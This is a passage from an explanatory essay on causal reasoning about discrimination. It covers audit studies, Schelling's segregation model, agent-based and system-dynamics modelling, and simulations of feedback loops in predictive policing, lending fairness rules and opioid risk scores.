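In an ordinary intervention, the researcher cuts a variable off from its usual causes. A name cut off from race would carry no information about race, and the audit would only test how employers react to names. Auditors therefore change the name to one the applicant might plausibly have had if their race had been different. Weinberger calls this signal manipulation. The arrow from the category (race) to the signal (the name) need not be an ordinary causal link, as long as the signal reliably tracks the category outside the experiment.

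Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a seller can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Society decides that originals are worth more, but being an original is different from being labelled as one. Similarly, race can be a social construct without being identical to the signs people use to recognise it.

Choosing the signal takes knowledge of the society. For a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out CVs under stereotypically Black and white names, which they chose using birth records and a survey. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African-American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) argues that auditors compare Gregs with Jamals, and never Katies with Claires, because Greg and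 Jamal carry the social meanings of white and Black. The essay uses this point against audits, on the ground that their logic treats race as a surface trait. Weinberger can accept the point about names, because on his account a name matters only as a signal of a social status.

The account also covers studies in which nobody changes a signal directly. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared racial disparities in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. Under that assumption, darkness changes the signal of race that officers receive, as changing the name does in an audit. A larger disparity in daylight would be evidence that officers were using race.

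Signal manipulation fails when there are too many signals. After the first Clinton–Trump debate in 2016, a group of academics commissioned a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words and a woman spoke Donald Trump's, with the original gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than they had liked the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. Clinton's sex may still have counted against her, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's. Perhaps the actor should have smiled less, and changed his tone and posture too. Weinberger sees no obvious end to the list of such changes. If an experimenter would have to change nearly everything, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man is hardly different from asking how male and female politicians fare in general.

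He therefore expects cases to range from CVs, where one signal can be isolated, to encounters in which race or sex affects everything. *Causal agnosticism about race* is more cautious, arguing that the conditions for inferring a cause are often not met for race, so researchers may reasonably withhold judgement on whether race is a cause.

The career-break employer is an intermediate case. An auditor who changes only the names finds no effect, while one who also gives each set of forms its usual share of career breaks finds a six-point effect. Weinberger accepts that choosing between the two audits requires a judgement about what counts as discrimination, which the experiment cannot supply. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't think that tests of discrimination are impossible, but in a later article, *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, they say that any such test needs a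 theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, and that researchers rarely acknowledge, let alone defend, the theories they use.

The remaining disagreement is narrower than the original one. Weinberger holds that once somebody has made the choices, changing the signal is a sound test of whether an employer discriminates. He adds that the law depends on this, because an employer may legally reject someone out of dislike but not because of race, and courts have to tell the two apart. This is a good reason to want the distinction, but it doesn't show that the distinction always exists. Weinberger also concedes that his account cannot separate the influence of race from that of class.

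### One variable standing for many

Causal abstraction is a more technical reply. Huang, Lu and Tolbert (2025), in *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences*, explain that other theorists proposed it to answer the worry about modularity. Race or sex becomes a high-level variable, and each of its values stands for a set of combinations of lower-level features. To intervene on the high-level variable, one sets the lower-level features to any combination in the chosen set. For this to make sense, all the combinations in a set must have the same effect:

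```
P(Y | do(x1)) = P(Y | do(x2))   for any x1 and x2 in the same set
```

Here "do" marks an intervention, and x1 and x2 are two combinations of features. The example uses two features of a job application, the name and whether there is a career break. "Man" stands for the first two rows of the table and "woman" for the last two. The figures are the interview rates that would result at two employers if the features were set as each row shows.

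| Features on the form | Employer that marks down women's names | Employer that rejects career breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Man's name, no break | 20% | 20% |
| Man's name, break | 20% | 0% |
| Woman's name, no break | 12% | 20% |
| Woman's name, break | 12% | 0% |

The construction works for the employer that marks down women's names. Setting sex to "woman" gives 12 per cent whether or not the applicant has had a career break, so "being a woman lowers an applicant's chances by eight points" has a definite meaning. Career breaks are now part of the variable for sex, so no arrow runs from sex to career breaks, and nobody has to imagine changing a part of sex while sex stays the same. This answers the objection that diagrams confuse what constitutes sex with what sex causes. The analyst must also state which features make up the category, so others can challenge the list.

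The construction fails for the employer that rejects career breaks, because setting sex to "woman" could mean 20 per cent or zero, depending on whether her form shows a break. An analyst might average over the women who actually apply, but that average depends on how many of them have had breaks. It is 12 per cent in a town where 40 per cent of women's forms show a break, and 16 per cent in a town where 20 per cent do. If a tenth of men's forms show breaks in both towns, men get 18 per cent in each. The supposed effect of being a woman would then be six percentage points in the first town and two in the second, even though the employer treats forms the same way in both. Grouping the rows by career break would pass the test, but the high-level variable would no longer be sex.

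Huang and colleagues call it an open empirical question whether age, race and gender can pass this test. They extended software that groups combinations of features by their estimated effects, and applied it to several datasets, including data on a job-training programme and on voting. The software reduced the number of variables and identified groups for which effects differed. But these groups need not match anyone's idea of a race or a sex, so the results don't settle whether race or sex can serve as the high-level variable.

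Part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument also still holds. In the table, a career break is the same feature everywhere, but recruiters may interpret a break differently in a society where mostly women take them than in one where men take just as many. No list of individual applicants' features captures that difference. An analyst could add the society's pattern of breaks to the list, but no employer or auditor can change that variable.

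### Measuring social conditions instead

Tang, London and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, would shift attention from people's attributes to the conditions they live in. ("Sensitive attributes" are more or less what the law calls protected attributes.) A social determinant, by their definition, meets three conditions:

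- It describes a setting, such as a neighbourhood, a school or a jurisdiction, and everyone in the setting shares its value.
- It differs between settings largely because of social forces such as funding and policy.
- If it is an average over the people in an area, the area's boundaries do not depend on those people's characteristics.

School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies as a cause because, as Tang and colleagues remark, one can improve an area's schools. The postcode itself doesn't qualify, because it is only a label and can't be improved.

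They object that analysts who use causal diagrams intervene on the wrong thing. An arrow from race to education may stand for school funding and access to colleges, but the analyst calculates its effect by changing race, which no policy can do. Changing school funding is a different intervention with its own effect. Even a diagram that puts funding between race and education treats funding as a result of a person's race, although an underfunded school affects pupils of every race.

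Measuring conditions directly can reveal differences that comparing groups hides. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas that Tang and colleagues studied, $23,800 in the middle ones and $18,800 in the most deprived. This is weak evidence that where people live affects their income, because people with more money can move to less deprived areas and the deprivation index ranks areas by socioeconomic disadvantage.

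Tang and colleagues give a better example from medicine. In one American healthcare system with a uniform guideline on breast-cancer screening, the median age at first screening differed by nearly five years between white women in poor areas and those in rich areas. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in a poor area, early detections rose from about 1,367 to 1,461 when the women followed the rich area's pattern of screening ages. The simulation estimates what earlier screening might achieve but does not show what would bring it about, and Tang and colleagues say they draw no causal conclusion about the barriers.

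In the career-break case, the two towns might provide different amounts of childcare. If that is why women in one town take half as many breaks, the other town's council can change how much childcare it provides. The council can find out whether childcare explains the difference without settling what sex is.

But childcare would not explain why women take more breaks than men in both towns. Comparing areas is generally a poor way to study the effects of sex, because men and women mostly live in the same places. It would also miss an employer that marks down applicants with women's names wherever they live. Tang and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their model of college admissions. The model assumes that race makes no difference to academic preparation among applicants from the same region, so it leaves out discrimination within a school.

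Some researchers suggest models that combine personal attributes with local conditions. These are harder to build because people also change the places they live in. One family's higher income raises the neighbourhood's average and may affect the neighbours, which violates the usual assumption that a change to one person doesn't affect others' outcomes. Such a model could detect an employer that rates applicants lower for having women's names, but whoever builds it has to include sex as a variable and decide whether a career break is an effect of sex or part of it.

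## How a simulation turns a proposed mechanism into a result

When people influence one another, as neighbours do, knowing every rule they follow may not be enough to predict the outcome. An agent-based model computes the outcome by repeatedly applying the rules to simulated individuals, called agents. Agents often represent people, but Manzo and Sage point out that they can also represent cells, firms or states.

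### Building a model

Take the employer whose handbook lets recommended applicants skip the filter. Suppose one of its teams has ten members, all men, although half of all applicants are women and nobody at the company prefers men. A modeller who suspects the recommendations could proceed as follows:

1. State the outcome to be explained, which is a team of one sex.
2. Choose the agents and their attributes. Here they are ten employees, each with a sex, and the team starts with five women and five men.
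3. Write the rules. Each month a random employee leaves, and one of the others recommends a former colleague of their own sex, who gets the job.
4. Fix who interacts with whom. Any of the nine remaining employees is equally likely to make the recommendation.
5. Run the program many times with different random numbers.
6. Change one rule, leave the rest alone, and compare. For example, the team could fill its vacancies from open applications, with a filter and recruiters that ignore sex.

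The loop for the original rules is short:

```
for each run:
    team = 5 women and 5 men
    for each of 240 months:
        remove one employee at random
        choose one of the remaining nine at random
        add a new employee of the same sex as the one chosen
    record the number of women in the team
```

This model is so small that one can calculate its results exactly, and the program would approach these figures as the number of runs grew:

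| How the team fills vacancies | Teams of one sex after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Always by recommendation | Over 99% |
| By recommendation or open application, decided by a coin toss | 2.5% |
| Always by open application | 0.2% |

So recommendations alone can produce an all-male team. They produce all-female teams just as often, and the average number of women across all runs stays at five under every rule. An analyst who compared only the averages would conclude that recommendations don't affect the sex of the staff, and someone who ran the program once and got ten men might conclude that the rules favour men. Dammann (2021) explains in *Agent-Based Models as Etio-Prognostic Explanations* that the general reason for repeating the run is that random draws make each one come out differently, so the model's result is a range of outcomes.

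### Schelling's model of segregation

The best-known agent-based model, from Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), does not require a computer. Schelling used it to study what happens when people care about the make-up of their neighbourhood and can move. He told readers they could repeat his experiment on a line in five minutes, or on a board with a roll of pennies and a roll of nickels.

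A smaller version has seven people of each kind in a row. Each person's neighbours are the two nearest people on each side (fewer at the ends), and everyone wants at least half of their neighbours to be of their own kind. Dissatisfied people take turns from left to right, each moving to the nearest place that meets this demand and squeezing in between the people there.

```
Start:               O O X O O X X O X O O X X X
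After first move:    O O O O X X X O X O O X X X
After second move:   O O O O X X X X O O O X X X
```

Six people are dissatisfied at the start. The first is the X in third place, whose four neighbours are all Os. It passes two Os and settles next to the pair of Xs. This move also gives the next two people on the list enough neighbours of their own kind, so they stay where they are. The O in eighth place still has three Xs among its four neighbours, so it passes one X and joins the two Os beyond. Everyone is now satisfied, and the two moves have raised the share of neighbours who are alike from 40 to 64 per cent.

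Schelling's row had 35 people of each kind, and each person looked at the four neighbours on either side. At first 26 of the 70 were dissatisfied. After two rounds of moving everyone was content, and the row had formed six solid blocks averaging 12 people each. About 81.5 per cent of neighbours were alike, and 30 people had no neighbour of the other kind, although nobody had asked for more than half their neighbours to be like them. A row that alternated one by one, or in pairs, would have satisfied everyone apart from the people at the ends.

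The mixing disappears because each move changes other people's surroundings. When a person leaves, similar people nearby have one fewer neighbour of their own kind, so they may leave too. The person's arrival also makes the new place more attractive to their own kind and less attractive to the other.

Schelling also tested preferences of different strengths on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, about a third of it empty, where people counted the eight surrounding squares as their neighbourhood. When everyone demanded that half their neighbours be alike, like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by about four to one or more. When they demanded about a third, the ratio was below 1.5 to one, and he called the segregation slight. Antosz, Szczepanska and colleagues (2022) write in *Sensemaking of causality in agent-based models* that the model shows a fully segregated society arising from a slight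 preference. That claim is stronger than Schelling's results support. A demand for half is mild in that it is compatible with thorough mixing, but segregation rose steeply between demands of about 35 and 50 per cent.

The model shows that a segregated city is not, by itself, evidence that its residents want segregation. It also makes it harder to infer what they do want. In another of Schelling's trials, people wanted three neighbours of their own kind and did not care how many of the other kind lived nearby, and about three quarters of neighbours were still of the same kind at the end.

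Schelling's model does not establish how any real city became segregated. Schelling left out organised exclusion, legal or illegal, and the sorting of rich from poor, and he said his own subject might rank third in importance behind those two. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has "absolutely nothing to do with" how racial segregation in America began. This is consistent with Schelling's argument. He suggested that economic differences might start the separation and individual choices complete it, in which case removing the differences might not undo the result. Whether that happened in Chicago, for example, depends on who could buy homes there and how they chose them, and the model provides no evidence about either.

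### Growing a pattern in order to explain it

Joshua Epstein, a leading advocate of agent-based models, turned this way of working into a standard for explanation. Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, asks how the local interactions of many different individuals, with no central control, could generate a given pattern. To explain the pattern, one has to "grow" it from such interactions. In logical notation, with G for "somebody has generated it" and E for "somebody has explained it", his rule is:

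```
for every pattern x:   not G(x)  implies  not E(x)
```

Epstein was criticizing a kind of argument common in economics, which shows that once people are in a certain arrangement, nobody gains by being the only one to leave. He accepted that this may explain why the arrangement lasts, but objected that it leaves out how people got there. In the hiring example, "the men recommend men" explains why an all-male team stays all male, while the run that starts with five women explains how the team could have become all male.

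The rule does not work in reverse, because a model can generate a pattern without explaining it. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, imagines a model of the Anasazi, who once farmed in what is now Arizona, in which the villagers reach their true settlements by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded. The model would generate the right map but would not explain why the villagers settled where they did. A model that generates the pattern is therefore only a candidate explanation, and Epstein expects other models to generate it equally well.

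A simulation can also be informative when it fails to reproduce a pattern. Epstein and colleagues modeled the Anasazi of Long House Valley, using a reconstruction of the valley's water, soil and droughts between the years 800 and 1300. Simulated households chose farmland and homes according to environmental conditions. The simulated population fell sharply around 1300, as the real one did, but some households stayed, whereas the real Anasazi all left. This suggests that the valley could still have fed some people, and that something besides the harvest drove them out. The inference is tentative because the model generally overestimated the population.

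*ABM fundamentalism* (2016), a post on Daniel Little's blog, criticises Epstein for making "growing" the outcome a condition on every social explanation. If an employer's filter rejects any form with a career break, and more women's forms show breaks, those two facts explain the gap in interviews, even though no applicant interacts with any other. Epstein could answer that applying the rule to 2,000 forms and counting those that pass also generates the gap, since he allows that the method does not need a computer. But then "growing" means little more than showing how individual steps add up to the total, which most people who want mechanisms already ask for. If the standard instead requires many autonomous agents who interact, it suits Schelling's neighbourhoods but not the filter.

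A later essay, *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), argues that a modeller need not grow everything in a model, since that would start a regress like the one Kincaid describes. But whatever the modeller assumes remains unexplained. The team model assumes that employees' former colleagues are the same sex as they are, so it can't explain why workplaces were segregated in the first place.

### What a simulation can discover

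In a strict sense, a simulation can only give back what its author put in. Epstein argues that every run is a deduction from the starting state and the rules to the final state. Random numbers don't change this, because a computer produces them by a fixed formula from a starting number, called the seed. The same seed gives exactly the same run. Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, also holds that simulations are arguments, and that this is why they can yield new knowledge.

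People can believe something without knowing everything that follows from it. Schelling found that as a minority gets smaller, the clusters it forms get larger, although his rules contain no statement about cluster size. He discovered why by following the moves. Dissatisfied people settle where enough of their own kind already live close together, and such places become rare faster than the minority shrinks, so more people gather at each one. He also found that limiting how far people could travel could get all of them the neighbourhood they wanted with less travelling. Those who could not reach a satisfactory place had to settle for one with three similar neighbours out of eight. Such places are more common, and they soon grew as others arrived.

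In *The argument from surprise*, Currie (2020) distinguishes the surprise of a new observation, typical of experiments, from the surprise of combining things we already know, typical of simulations. Manzo and Sage add that when a model's rules come from data, the link between those rules and the large-scale pattern is new knowledge, because it was not in the data. For example, a survey might establish how often employees recommend people of their own sex, but it would not show that a team of ten will probably consist of one sex within a few years.

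A simulation doesn't show that its premises are true. Dammann adapts a slogan of Nancy Cartwright's into "no mechanisms in, no mechanisms out," meaning that a model can represent a real mechanism only if its author already knew something about it. One of Dammann's examples, a model of COVID-19 in France, had 194 parameters. Of the 33 that described social contacts, 22 were assumptions because no data were available.

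A simulation can, however, show both potential outcomes for the same agent, which Holland's Fundamental Problem rules out for real people. A modeller can save the random seed and run a hiring model twice, changing only the name on one application. (Each agent needs its own series of random numbers, or the change may also alter other agents' random draws.) Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, call such comparisons computational experiments and complain that agent-based modellers have simulated too much and experimented too little. The comparison gives the effect of the name under the model's rules without confounding, and more runs can remove any sampling error. If those rules are wrong, the estimate will be wrong too, however precise it is.

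Researchers who know the true mechanism inside a model can also use it to test statistical methods. Manzo and Sage describe a dispute over whether friends influence each other's health or whether similar people simply become friends. Researchers built a simulated population in which they could switch each process on or off, then ran the disputed statistical analysis on the resulting data. The analysis correctly detected whether friends influenced each other, but not whether similar people had sought each other out. Auditors could test their methods in the same way, on a simulated employer whose bias they had programmed.

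"Discovering a mechanism by simulation" usually means that someone proposed a mechanism and found that it would be enough to produce the pattern. More literally, it can mean that a program searches for the mechanism. *Inverse Generative Social Science* proposes that modellers supply only the building blocks of rules and let a program combine them, keep the combinations whose results come closest to the observed pattern, and vary those again. For the all-male team, the building blocks might include sex, friendship and experience, and the program might produce a rule nobody had thought of, or several that reproduce the pattern equally well. No rule could include a cause that the modellers had left out of the building blocks.

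### Several kinds of cause in one model

Agent-based models seem to belong to the production view of causation, since agents act and a collective outcome results. Antosz and colleagues accept this but argue that the parts of a model can carry causal claims of other kinds. They give three examples:

- A model of voles in a French valley moved individual animals around the landscape, but used an ordinary growth equation for the number of young in each patch.
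- In a model of an online game, players swapped places to gather with others of their colour. The researchers used regression on real games to estimate how likely a player was to request a swap in various circumstances, and gave the agents those probabilities.
- For a model of employees who work less than their managers expect, researchers interviewed both groups. From the interviews they learned the order of events, from the manager's guess at a task's difficulty to the employee's report that it was done.

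The whole can also affect its parts. Antosz and colleagues cite a version of Schelling's model in which each neighbourhood has a crime rate that affects its house prices, and prices limit where people can move. The clusters also appeared in this version.

This flexibility creates a risk that Antosz and colleagues do not dwell on. If a modeller takes a rule from a regression, any confounding in the regression carries over into the simulation. Suppose a modeller estimates from old records that men recommend men 80 per cent of the time and builds this in as a fixed rule. If the men did so only because their previous workplaces employed few women, the rate will change as workplaces do, and the simulation's forecast for a new hiring policy will be wrong.

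### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

System dynamics, a method that the engineer Jay Forrester pioneered, also follows a process through time, but it works with totals instead of individuals. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the number of women in a team. Flows are the rates at which it fills and empties, here hiring and leaving. Feedback occurs when a stock affects its own flows, as when the women in the team recommend more women. With w for the number of women, the team that hires only by recommendation becomes:

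```
women next month = w + (women hired) − (women leaving)
                 = w + w/10 − w/10
                 = w
```

Under the single equation, a team that starts with five women always has five. The agent-based version of the same rules produced single-sex teams more than 99% of the time. These results are consistent because five is the average over all the teams, and hardly any team is close to that average. In an organisation of 1,000 people with the same turnover, chance would take more than 500 years, on average, to remove one sex, so the single equation would be a good guide for any practical purpose.

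The choice of model also depends on its purpose. *Inverse Generative Social Science* notes that equations for a whole population may give the same epidemic curve as a model with individual agents, and that the equations may be enough for someone who only wants to predict the total. They are less useful to someone who wants to change what individuals know or do, because they don't represent individuals.

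Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, draws one fairness problem in three ways, which makes it easier to see what each kind of diagram can represent. The problem is set in hiring and involves a protected attribute, an applicant's qualifications, the data that partly measure them (such as experience and education), the decision to reject a CV, and what happens afterwards. The first diagram is an engineer's block diagram of a machine-learning system, the second is a causal network like those of Plečko and Bareinboim, and the third is a causal loop diagram from system dynamics. The causal loop diagram marks each arrow with a plus if the two variables move in the same direction and a minus if they move in opposite directions. A loop with an even number of minuses reinforces a change, and a loop with an odd number counteracts it.

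| Representation | What it can express | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Block diagram | Data enter the model, a decision comes out, and its outcome may become new data | Why the groups' data differ |
| Causal network | Direct and indirect routes from the attribute to the decision | Feedback, unless each round has its own variables |
| Causal loop diagram | Feedback between groups, its direction, and delays | How strong and how fast each loop is |
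| Stocks and flows with equations | The size of each total over time | Differences and interactions between individuals |
| Agent-based model | Individuals, chance, and who meets whom | Nothing in principle, but every rule needs a justification |

Lam covers the first three. His causal networks show how two people can draw the same arrow from race to qualifications but disagree about whether the resulting difference is bias. The loop diagram adds time. In the "success to the successful" loop, a group that receives more resources does better, and its success is then used as data to justify giving it more. Another loop, "limits to success", slows the leading group down and lets the other group catch up.

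From these loops and a third, in which a group comes to depend on outside help, Lam concludes that affirmative action narrows gaps in the short run but harms the disadvantaged group in the long run, while ignoring race eventually closes the gap. The diagram cannot support that conclusion, because some of its loops push in opposite directions and Lam neither assigns numbers to them nor runs a simulation. If one loop widens a ten-point gap by 10 per cent of its size each year and another narrows it by 5 per cent, the gap after ten years is about 16 points. If the two rates are swapped, it is about six. The arrows and signs are the same either way, so the forecast depends on rates that someone would have to measure.

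## What simulations found in policing, lending and online dating

Researchers have used simulations mostly to study systems whose decisions change the data or the people they deal with later. Police record crime where they patrol, borrowers who default have worse credit scores when they next apply, and people's tastes in partners shift with their experience of dating. In such systems, a disparity can grow over time even if each decision looks reasonable at the time.

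### Policing: records that direct the next patrol

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to forecast where crime will occur, and police departments use the forecasts to decide where to send officers. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the use of one such program, PredPol, to look for drug crime in Oakland, California. They gave the program the city's historical records and used public health data to estimate where drug users lived. The forecasts differed greatly from that estimate, and police following them would have returned repeatedly to the same neighbourhoods.

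Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained why with a simple model, an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with a red ball for each recorded incident in region A and a black ball for each one in region B.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back, and patrols the region that matches its colour.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

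Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and every patrol finds a crime in whichever region it visits. The first few days might go like this:

| Day | Balls in the urn (A / B) | Chance of patrolling A | Region drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 50% | A |
| 2 | 2 / 1 | 67% | A |
| 3 | 3 / 1 | 75% | B |
| 4 | 3 / 2 | 60% | A |
| 5 | 4 / 2 | 67% | |

After four days, A has twice as many recorded incidents as B, although the regions have the same amount of crime. The chance that the first four patrols all go to A is one in five (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5), compared with one in sixteen if the officer tossed a coin each day. In the long run, A's share of patrols settles at a level that, from this start, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. If crime rates were lower but still equal, the process would only be slower.

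With a longer record, the long-run split of patrols depends more on past recorded incidents and less on chance. The two Oakland neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If crime were equally common in both, the first neighbourhood would still permanently receive about 62 per cent of patrols in the urn model, plus or minus three percentage points.

If crime rates differ at all, the region with more crime eventually gets every patrol, but this can take a very long time. Ensign and colleagues give the example of two regions where 10 and 11 per cent of patrols find a crime. From an even start, the recorded incidents in the second region would have to grow about 31-billion-fold, on the average path, before that region got even 90 per cent of patrols. No police force will record that many incidents, so in practice a one-point difference in crime matters much less than the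 records the force starts with.

The process is faster when crime rates differ more and old records drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland neighbourhoods using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. They also gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of removal each day, because PredPol gives less weight to older incidents. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime, which they take as the goal, would put 56.7 per cent of officers in the first neighbourhood. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share approached 100 per cent.

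Police also hear about crime from residents, who can call whether or not an officer is nearby. If residents' reports and crimes found by officers have equal weight, the same model settles at about 60 per cent for the first neighbourhood, which reduces the error to three percentage points. This assumes that residents are equally likely to report crime in every neighbourhood, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful.

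Their correction discards some of the officers' finds. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds a ball for the find only if the two draws differ in colour. Suppose 90 of 100 patrols go to A and 10 to B, and half the patrols in each area find a crime, giving 45 finds in A and 5 in B. The rule keeps about a tenth of A's finds and nine tenths of B's, or 4.5 of each on average, so the new records match the equal crime rates.

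A department could filter its data this way without altering the software. Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on PredPol's prediction method in 300 simulated runs, each covering a year. The ordinary forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right share, while the corrected ones varied around it. The urn model, in which the share rises steadily towards 100 per cent, therefore simplifies even the simulated software.

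A one-time experiment would miss the feedback. If a department randomly divided one day's patrols between two regions with equal crime, officers would find crime equally often in both, and an analyst would rightly conclude that the regions were alike. But the analyst could not tell from this that the crimes officers find determine where they patrol later. In the urn that starts with one ball of each colour, finding the first crime in A instead of B raises A's expected long-run share of patrols from one third to two thirds, but in a one-day study it would count as a single incident.

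These studies show that the mechanism is possible, not that it has operated anywhere. Lum and Isaac simulated a hypothetical deployment, and the drug-use rates are estimates. To show the mechanism in practice, researchers would need evidence from a department's own logs that crimes found on software-directed patrols changed later forecasts. A department that fed its software only residents' reports would not have this feedback loop.

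### Lending: when a fairness rule lowers credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked what happens to borrowers after a bank adopts a fairness rule in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their model, each applicant has a credit score that predicts the chance of repayment, and the bank lends to everyone above a cutoff. They compared three policies. A profit-only bank lends whenever it expects to make money. Under equal lending rates, it must lend to the same share of each group. Under equal opportunity, it must lend to the same share of those in each group who would repay.

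In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If p is the chance of repayment, the expected change is:

```
change in score = 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)
```

A loan raises borrowers' scores on average if p, the probability of repayment, is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs p to be above four fifths to make a profit on average. Loans to people between those two points lose the bank money on average but raise the borrowers' scores. Below two thirds, the average loan loses the bank money and lowers the borrower's score.

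In an invented group of 100 people, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 have a 75 per cent chance, and 60 have a 50 per cent chance.

| Who gets a loan | Lending rate | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 safest | 20% | +10.5 |
| The 40 safest | 40% | +14.25 |
| The 40 safest and 20 others | 60% | +6.75 |
| The 40 safest and 40 others | 80% | −0.75 |

A bank that sought only profit would lend to 20 per cent of the group. A rule that raised this to 40 per cent would help the group, but one that raised it to 80 per cent would leave the group worse off than if the bank had made no loans. Requiring equal lending rates could have the second effect if the group is small and the bank makes most of its money by lending to 80 per cent of a larger, safer group. The bank would then rather lend too much to the small group than turn away good customers in the large one.

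Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal lending rates lowered Black borrowers' average score, while requiring equal opportunity had about the same effect on it as maximizing profit alone. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, neither rule lowered the average, because the bank was already so cautious without them.

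They also proved that either rule can raise, lower or not change a group's average score, depending on the group's scores. A bank that seeks only profit never lowers the average, provided that every loan it expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. A lender that profits from fees on loans people cannot repay would not meet that condition. Fairness rules do better when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay, because the bank is then refusing people who would have benefited.

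An audit on the day of the decisions would show that the rule had equalised lending but would miss the later defaults. A bank could detect the harm by randomising the rule across branches and measuring scores two years later. But a trial that compared only 20 with 80 per cent would not show that 40 per cent was better than either. The equation can show this because it relates each loan to its consequence.

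Liu and colleagues call this relation a "causal mechanism", though it is an equation rather than an account of parts and activities. The credit scores and repayment rates are real, but the modellers chose the 75 and 150 points. If a default lowered a score by 75 points instead of 150, the riskiest people in the invented group would see no change in their scores on average, and no lending rate would lower the group's score. The study shows that a fairness rule could do this kind of harm under plausible conditions, but it doesn't identify a bank where this happened.

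### Lending over many rounds

Liu and colleagues followed borrowers through one round of loans. In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) let the bank learn from its results and lend again. According to SwissCognitive's *Google's New ML Fairness Gym Has a Clear Mission* (2020), the equal-opportunity bank sometimes set a lower cutoff for the group with lower scores and lent it too much. That group's scores fell further, and the gap between the groups became wider than under the profit-only bank. The group also received more loans, so whether it was worse off depends on which outcomes are counted.

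Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes another result, which needs no defaults to explain it. A bank can give both groups equal opportunity every year and still fail to do so over the whole period. In this invented example, the figures are loans made out of the number of applicants who would have repaid:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
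| Year 2 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Both years | 66 of 120 (55%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |

Group A mostly applied in the strict year and group B in the generous one. An auditor who checked each year separately would approve the bank in both years. This result is arithmetic, so it holds for any real bank with figures like these, while the widening gap in scores is again only a possibility.

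### Which design choices matter

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that helps developers find out which design choices and uncertain facts deserve attention. The developer lists the choices, such as the bank's objective, and the uncertain facts, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. The program simulates combinations of these, repeating each with different random numbers until the average is stable, and then uses regression to see which of them account for the differences in long-term unfairness.

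| System | Combinations | Unfairness measured by | Most influential setting | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | 768 | Gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants | Whether the bank seeks only profit or equal opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | Gap in average risk score between men and women | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | Uneven allocation of patrols between districts | How much crime police discover outside predicted hotspots | 69% |

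In the opioid case, software shows doctors a score for each patient's risk of addiction. A patient whose doctor prescribes too little may visit other doctors, and those visits raise the score. The average gap between men and women grew from 0.25 to 2.86 per cent over the simulation, mostly when the developer chose an XGBoost model over a neural network.

In lending, the profit-only bank came out as fairer when fairness was measured by the largest increase in the approval gap since the start. A bank whose gap stays at 30 points gets a perfect result on this measure, and a bank whose gap goes from five points to ten does worse. The profit-only bank's gap therefore grew less, but it wasn't necessarily smaller.

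The shares of variation also depend on the ranges tried. She and her colleagues varied the discovery rate outside hotspots between 20 and 50 per cent, but the rate inside them only between 80 and 100 per cent. The outside rate accounted for about 15 times as much of the variation as the inside rate, but its effect per percentage point was less than three times as large. A police department unsure of both rates should therefore still consider what happens inside the hotspots.

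She and colleagues did not check their simulations against the real world, and they point out that trying every design on real people would be ethically questionable. They note that their results agree with those of Liu and colleagues and of Ensign and colleagues. This agreement is weak support, because the lending simulation uses the simulated bank from D'Amour and colleagues and credit data from the same source as Liu's, and models that share assumptions ought to agree. Developers can use FairSense to find which of a model's assumptions to investigate, but all three of its feedback loops remain possibilities.

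### When rejected people stop applying

The lending models so far take the supply of applicants as given. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, let it respond to the bank. Their simulated population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with incomes and other traits drawn from the Adult census dataset, in which men are better off. Borrowers who repay become wealthier. Each group's rate of applying then depends on its wealth and its past approvals:

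```
application rate = base rate (higher for wealthier groups)
                   + 0.3 × sum of e^(−2 × time since approval), over past approvals
```

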